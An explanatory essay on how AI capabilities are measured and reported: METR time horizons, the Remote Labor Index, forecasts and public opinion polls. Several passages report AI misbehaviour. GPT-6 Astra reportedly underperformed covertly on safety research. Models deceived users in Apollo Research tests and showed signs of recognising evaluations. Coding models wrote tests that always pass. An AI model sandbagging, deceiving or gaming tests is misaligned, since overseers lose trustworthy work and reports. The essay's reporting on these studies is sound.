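METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what agents can do by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025.

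METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any b. Suppose h is 27 hours and b is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. The agent then has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and a 99% chance on tasks that take about 16 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work cares more about these shorter lengths than about the 27 hours.

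METR (2026) estimated that measuring reliability near 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If errors made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

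Many people misread the time horizon. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite METR's chart as a sign that AGI is close, people worried about safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The tasks behind the chart come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The hours are how long people take to do the tasks, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they can do. The people timed are new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

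The growth in time horizons is better established than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

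METR's newer tests also show limits that the 27-hour figure doesn't capture. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use a horizon measured on tidy test tasks to forecast office work, but it doesn't make METR's measurements on those tasks wrong.

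### One result in three sentences

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects. It measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

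A writer could oversell this result by reporting that "AI can now do 41% of freelance work", or dismiss it by reporting that "even the best AI still fails at most freelance jobs". A precise report would say, "Anthropic reported on 9 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, at a high-effort setting, matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025."

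The overselling sentence generalizes from one set of projects to all freelance work, and from one model to all AI. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, each score only about 21%. The dismissive sentence is accurate about the projects in the index, but it omits that the best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Even the precise sentence leaves out the cost of each project and how much work a client would have to do to find the good results among the bad ones.

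### A split verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics had reason to doubt this, since the company stood to benefit from having a model that sounded powerful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and gave separate answers for two skills.

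Epoch found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, which means writing attacks that use weaknesses in a program. The jump was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so a company running software with known, unrepaired flaws had good reason to repair them quickly. Epoch judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, because the evidence didn't settle how many unknown flaws Mythos would find that existing tools would miss.

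## What accurate reporting does for public understanding of AI risk

Labenz thinks an accurate account of today's AI will also make people take its risks more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that people know so little about current systems that much of what they imagine as the future is already here. He argued that an accurate picture would give them "a healthier respect and even a little fear" of what may come. He concluded that describing the present is enough to get people's attention, although decision-makers should also look ahead.

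Learning what AI can do may not make people take its risks more seriously. When Wiblin asked why more people should find out, Labenz's first answer was that AI could make them more productive. A reader who learns that may become more enthusiastic but no more wary. Wiblin also described people who looked at GPT-4, judged it capable of "misdemeanours" at worst, and stopped worrying. They may have been right about GPT-4, but Wiblin thought it was a big mistake to ignore where AI might be in a couple of years.

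Wiblin also saw an advantage in Labenz's approach, because evidence about the present can correct a mistaken view quickly. If someone is unworried because they believe models can't pursue tasks on their own, you can show them a model doing so, however clumsily. A report can also show part of the trend by including an earlier result for comparison, as with the Remote Labor Index.

### Four thresholds to watch

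Labenz named several developments that he wanted people to notice as soon as they happened, including an AI deceiving its own user. He had never seen GPT-4 do this as a red-teamer, but Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, had recently reported some cases he had not yet studied. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

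Another was original discovery. In late 2023, Labenz could point to narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but he knew of no real breakthrough by a general system. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years.

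Labenz also wanted people to watch for situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself, its training and its circumstances, and for any sign of lasting goals. He called the idea vague and said that language models didn't seem to have goals of their own. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, described more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

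Labenz expected autonomy to grow gradually. He said agents could already split a goal into steps and recover from setbacks, "just not super well". He had just seen a report that a MultiOn agent had passed California's online driving test. The founder of the AI company Inflection had proposed a much harder test, whether an AI could make a million dollars online, but Labenz thought an easier one would be enough. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best public models had reached 27 hours.

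Deception and lasting goals depend partly on how a model tends to behave, so a report that a model can deceive people is incomplete unless it includes how often and in what circumstances the model does so. OpenAI gave such figures for GPT-6 Astra, which completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research.

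### Was AI stalling in 2025?

In 2025, the writer Cal Newport argued in the New Yorker that progress on language models had stalled. Labenz replied in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, a conversation with the podcast host Erik Torenberg. Labenz shared Newport's worry that students use AI to avoid mental effort, and admitted he did the same when programming. But he found it strange to move from describing these harms to reassuring people that AI wouldn't get much further.

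Newport argued, in Torenberg's summary, that bigger models and more data had brought large gains up to GPT-4 but smaller ones afterwards. Labenz agreed that nothing guarantees gains from scale, but thought developers might have found that post-training gave them a better return. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had scored about 65% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with about 50% for OpenAI's o3 models. It got right nearly a third of what the o3 models had missed. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4.5, which Labenz attributed to its high running costs.

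He also listed changes since GPT-4. The first public version could take in about 15 pages of text, while the newest models could work through dozens of research papers at once. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 2% to about 25% in roughly a year.

Labenz thought many people missed this progress because they compared GPT-5 with models only a few months older. A fault at launch also sent every question to the weaker of its two underlying models, so many people formed their first impressions of GPT-5 from that model alone.

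Labenz was fair to evidence against his view. A METR study had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, even though they believed it had sped them up. Labenz accepted the result and called the misperception interesting. He warned against applying the result to programmers in general, because those in the study knew their large, mature projects very well and had little practice with the AI tool. He also volunteered that most models still failed his own noughts-and-crosses puzzle.

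Readers can now compare Labenz's predictions with what happened. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours, and he calculated what would follow if horizons doubled every four months, a pace he called a little aggressive. At that pace, the horizon grows eightfold each year, reaching 16 hours, or two working days, after one year and 16 working days, or just over three weeks, after two. Labenz put the two-year figure too low, at two weeks.

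GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Starting from METR's slightly higher figure for GPT-5, doubling every four months would give about 31 hours after fifteen months. Doubling every seven months, the slower rate he mentioned, would give about 10 hours. METR's 27 hours is much closer to the faster projection, but the comparison is rough because METR measured it on newer, harder tasks.

Labenz also predicted that by 2027 or 2028, AI's important contributions to science would be obvious to everyone and its effects on the labour market would be undeniable. The mathematical results of 2026 fulfilled much of the first prediction early. The second isn't due yet, and Todd wrote in October 2026 that large effects on employment and GDP had not appeared.

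One of Labenz's remarks fits badly with the scout's rule of putting accuracy first. He said he would rather be mocked because things took twice as long as he expected than be unprepared when they happened. This makes sense as a rule for preparation, for the same reason that people insure houses that probably won't burn down. But a reporter who followed it would give readers dates that are systematically too early.

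### Failures that grow with power

Piper's case for concern started from things that had already gone wrong. In 2019, she told Wiblin and Harris about game-playing AI that hacked the game to give itself a high score, and about software that produced racially unequal results when predicting whether prisoners should get parole. She argued that developers were using techniques with visible failures, and that "scaling them up will mean scaling up the failure modes". Piper thought a sudden leap in AI's abilities was quite likely, but she wanted an argument that didn't depend on one, so that it would also make sense to readers who disagreed.

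Evidence from later models partly supports her view. In his 2025 reply to Newport, Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that coding models sometimes wrote tests that always passed, so that their code would appear to work. This is similar to the hacked high score, but in far more capable systems. Such behaviour doesn't have to become more frequent as models become more capable, though. Anthropic had reported cutting it by about two-thirds in Claude 4. Labenz expected a cycle in which strange behaviours appeared, developers reduced but didn't eliminate them, and people handed over larger and larger tasks.

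The harm can grow even while the failure rate falls. Labenz imagined an AI that does two weeks of work for a hundred dollars, with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking its user in some meaningful way. We would expect about 100 attacks in a million such jobs. Piper's argument is stronger as a claim about how much harm failures do than about how often they happen.

In her 2026 column for The Argument, Piper left readers to draw their own conclusions from AI's abilities. She wrote that someone can accept that AI does more than predict words without becoming an "AI booster". She saw reasons to expect little effect on jobs, and also reasons to expect the loss of most white-collar work within five years. She also saw reasons to think AI would never develop a will that could turn against humanity, and reasons to start calling your congressman.

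In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) writes that AI isn't vaporware (a product that companies promote but never deliver), but that the AI future "ABSOLUTELY is". He also complains that the industry now uses "AI" for everything from spam filters to systems that don't exist. His position is a problem for Labenz's argument because it shows that a person can accept what AI does today without becoming afraid of what comes next.

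### Alarm, races and advocacy

Some people think accurate reporting won't get enough attention to work. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that the writer Erik Hoel had made a fairly compelling case for shocking statements. Hoel's argument was that they widen the range of respectable opinion, and that nobody will care about AI risk until something gets their attention. Labenz answered that alarm-raisers and scouts have different roles. But he saw no use in calling Sam Altman a mass murderer, and he admitted that supporters of faster AI development could defend their own exaggerations in the same way, so each side's choices might make sense while the debate as a whole got worse.

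Wiblin's objection was more practical. Shock may help reach people who have never thought about AI, but he guessed that about 90% of the time such posts reach only the writer's followers and others already interested. In those cases, the posts provoke hostility without gaining new listeners.

Another worry is that stressing AI's power encourages companies and countries to race for it. Piper told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that she responded by making the subject "un-sexy" and by focusing on systems that escape their makers' control and so benefit no one, "including the creators". A reader who accepts this has less reason to want to win that race. However, this framing leaves out the advantages a country might gain from AI it can control, which a full account of AI's abilities must include.

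Accurate reporting might also ease the AI race between the United States and China. Labenz argued in a 2025 conversation that if the two countries' technology diverged, each would find it harder to know what the other had and to trust the other. Reliable reports on both countries' systems could reduce that uncertainty, though they could equally alarm whichever country learned it was behind.

A further objection is that if donors worried about AI fund much of the reporting on it, sceptics may struggle to be heard even when every article is accurate. Piper's former section at Vox shows how hard this is to judge. The Rockefeller Foundation funded it with a one-year grant, and she said the foundation gave little editorial direction and set no targets for page views. But she also said she had joined for effective altruist reasons. She hoped, among other things, that when a person chose to work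 on AI safety, their friends would think it sounded important and not like a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing".

That is an advocate's aim, and readers are entitled to know it, but it doesn't make the reporting wrong. Wiblin noticed that people could use motives to dismiss anyone, by calling worried experts biased and a worried public uninformed. Disclosure helps with bias in a single article, but only editors can correct an imbalance in which stories get written.

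### Who underestimated AI

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
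| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

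Most forecasters expected lower scores on both tests than Todd did, so they missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems until about 2054.

Several of these forecasts failed for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, and many of his own forecasts assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Forecasters also got some things right, including the absence of large economic effects so far. Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

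The results support Wiblin's caution more than Labenz's argument. Todd followed AI closely and still expected too little progress, so knowing the current state of AI well didn't keep him from misjudging the trend.

### What the polls measure

Americans are already worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

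In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but the question doesn't measure how big they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

None of these questions tests what people know about AI. Newport worried about AI's effects while believing that progress had stalled, and many respondents may hold the same two views. Feelings about AI also vary a great deal between countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People in many of those countries can use much the same chatbots as Americans, so knowledge of what the systems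 can do probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, offers slight evidence against Labenz's view. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later. But the relationship was weak, people may misjudge their own knowledge, and the researchers said it was unclear how informed the public's guesses were.

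### Experiments on changing minds

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI changes beliefs. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content more than in tone.

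The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers found no consistent sign that these headlines made people care less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about those harms than about existential risks throughout. These results count against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems.

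Hoes and Gilardi didn't test Labenz's claim, because their risk headlines told people about dangers directly and didn't describe what current systems can do. Their "capability" question also combined how likely AI was to cause harm with how likely it was to be capable of causing it, which they recognised as a flaw. A higher rating also isn't necessarily more accurate.

Arguments delivered in person seem to change newcomers' views the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued there that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went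 largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The study had no control group, one of its authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of people with machine-learning experience, also found that short readings didn't significantly change participants' agreement with statements about AI risk.

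To test Labenz's argument directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read either an accurate account of current AI or an article on another subject. They would then measure what readers had learned about AI's abilities, and whether those who learned more also changed their view of the risk. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that reading a single 2,000-word piece rarely changes anyone's understanding of a complicated idea, so the researchers would probably need to follow readers through many articles over several months.
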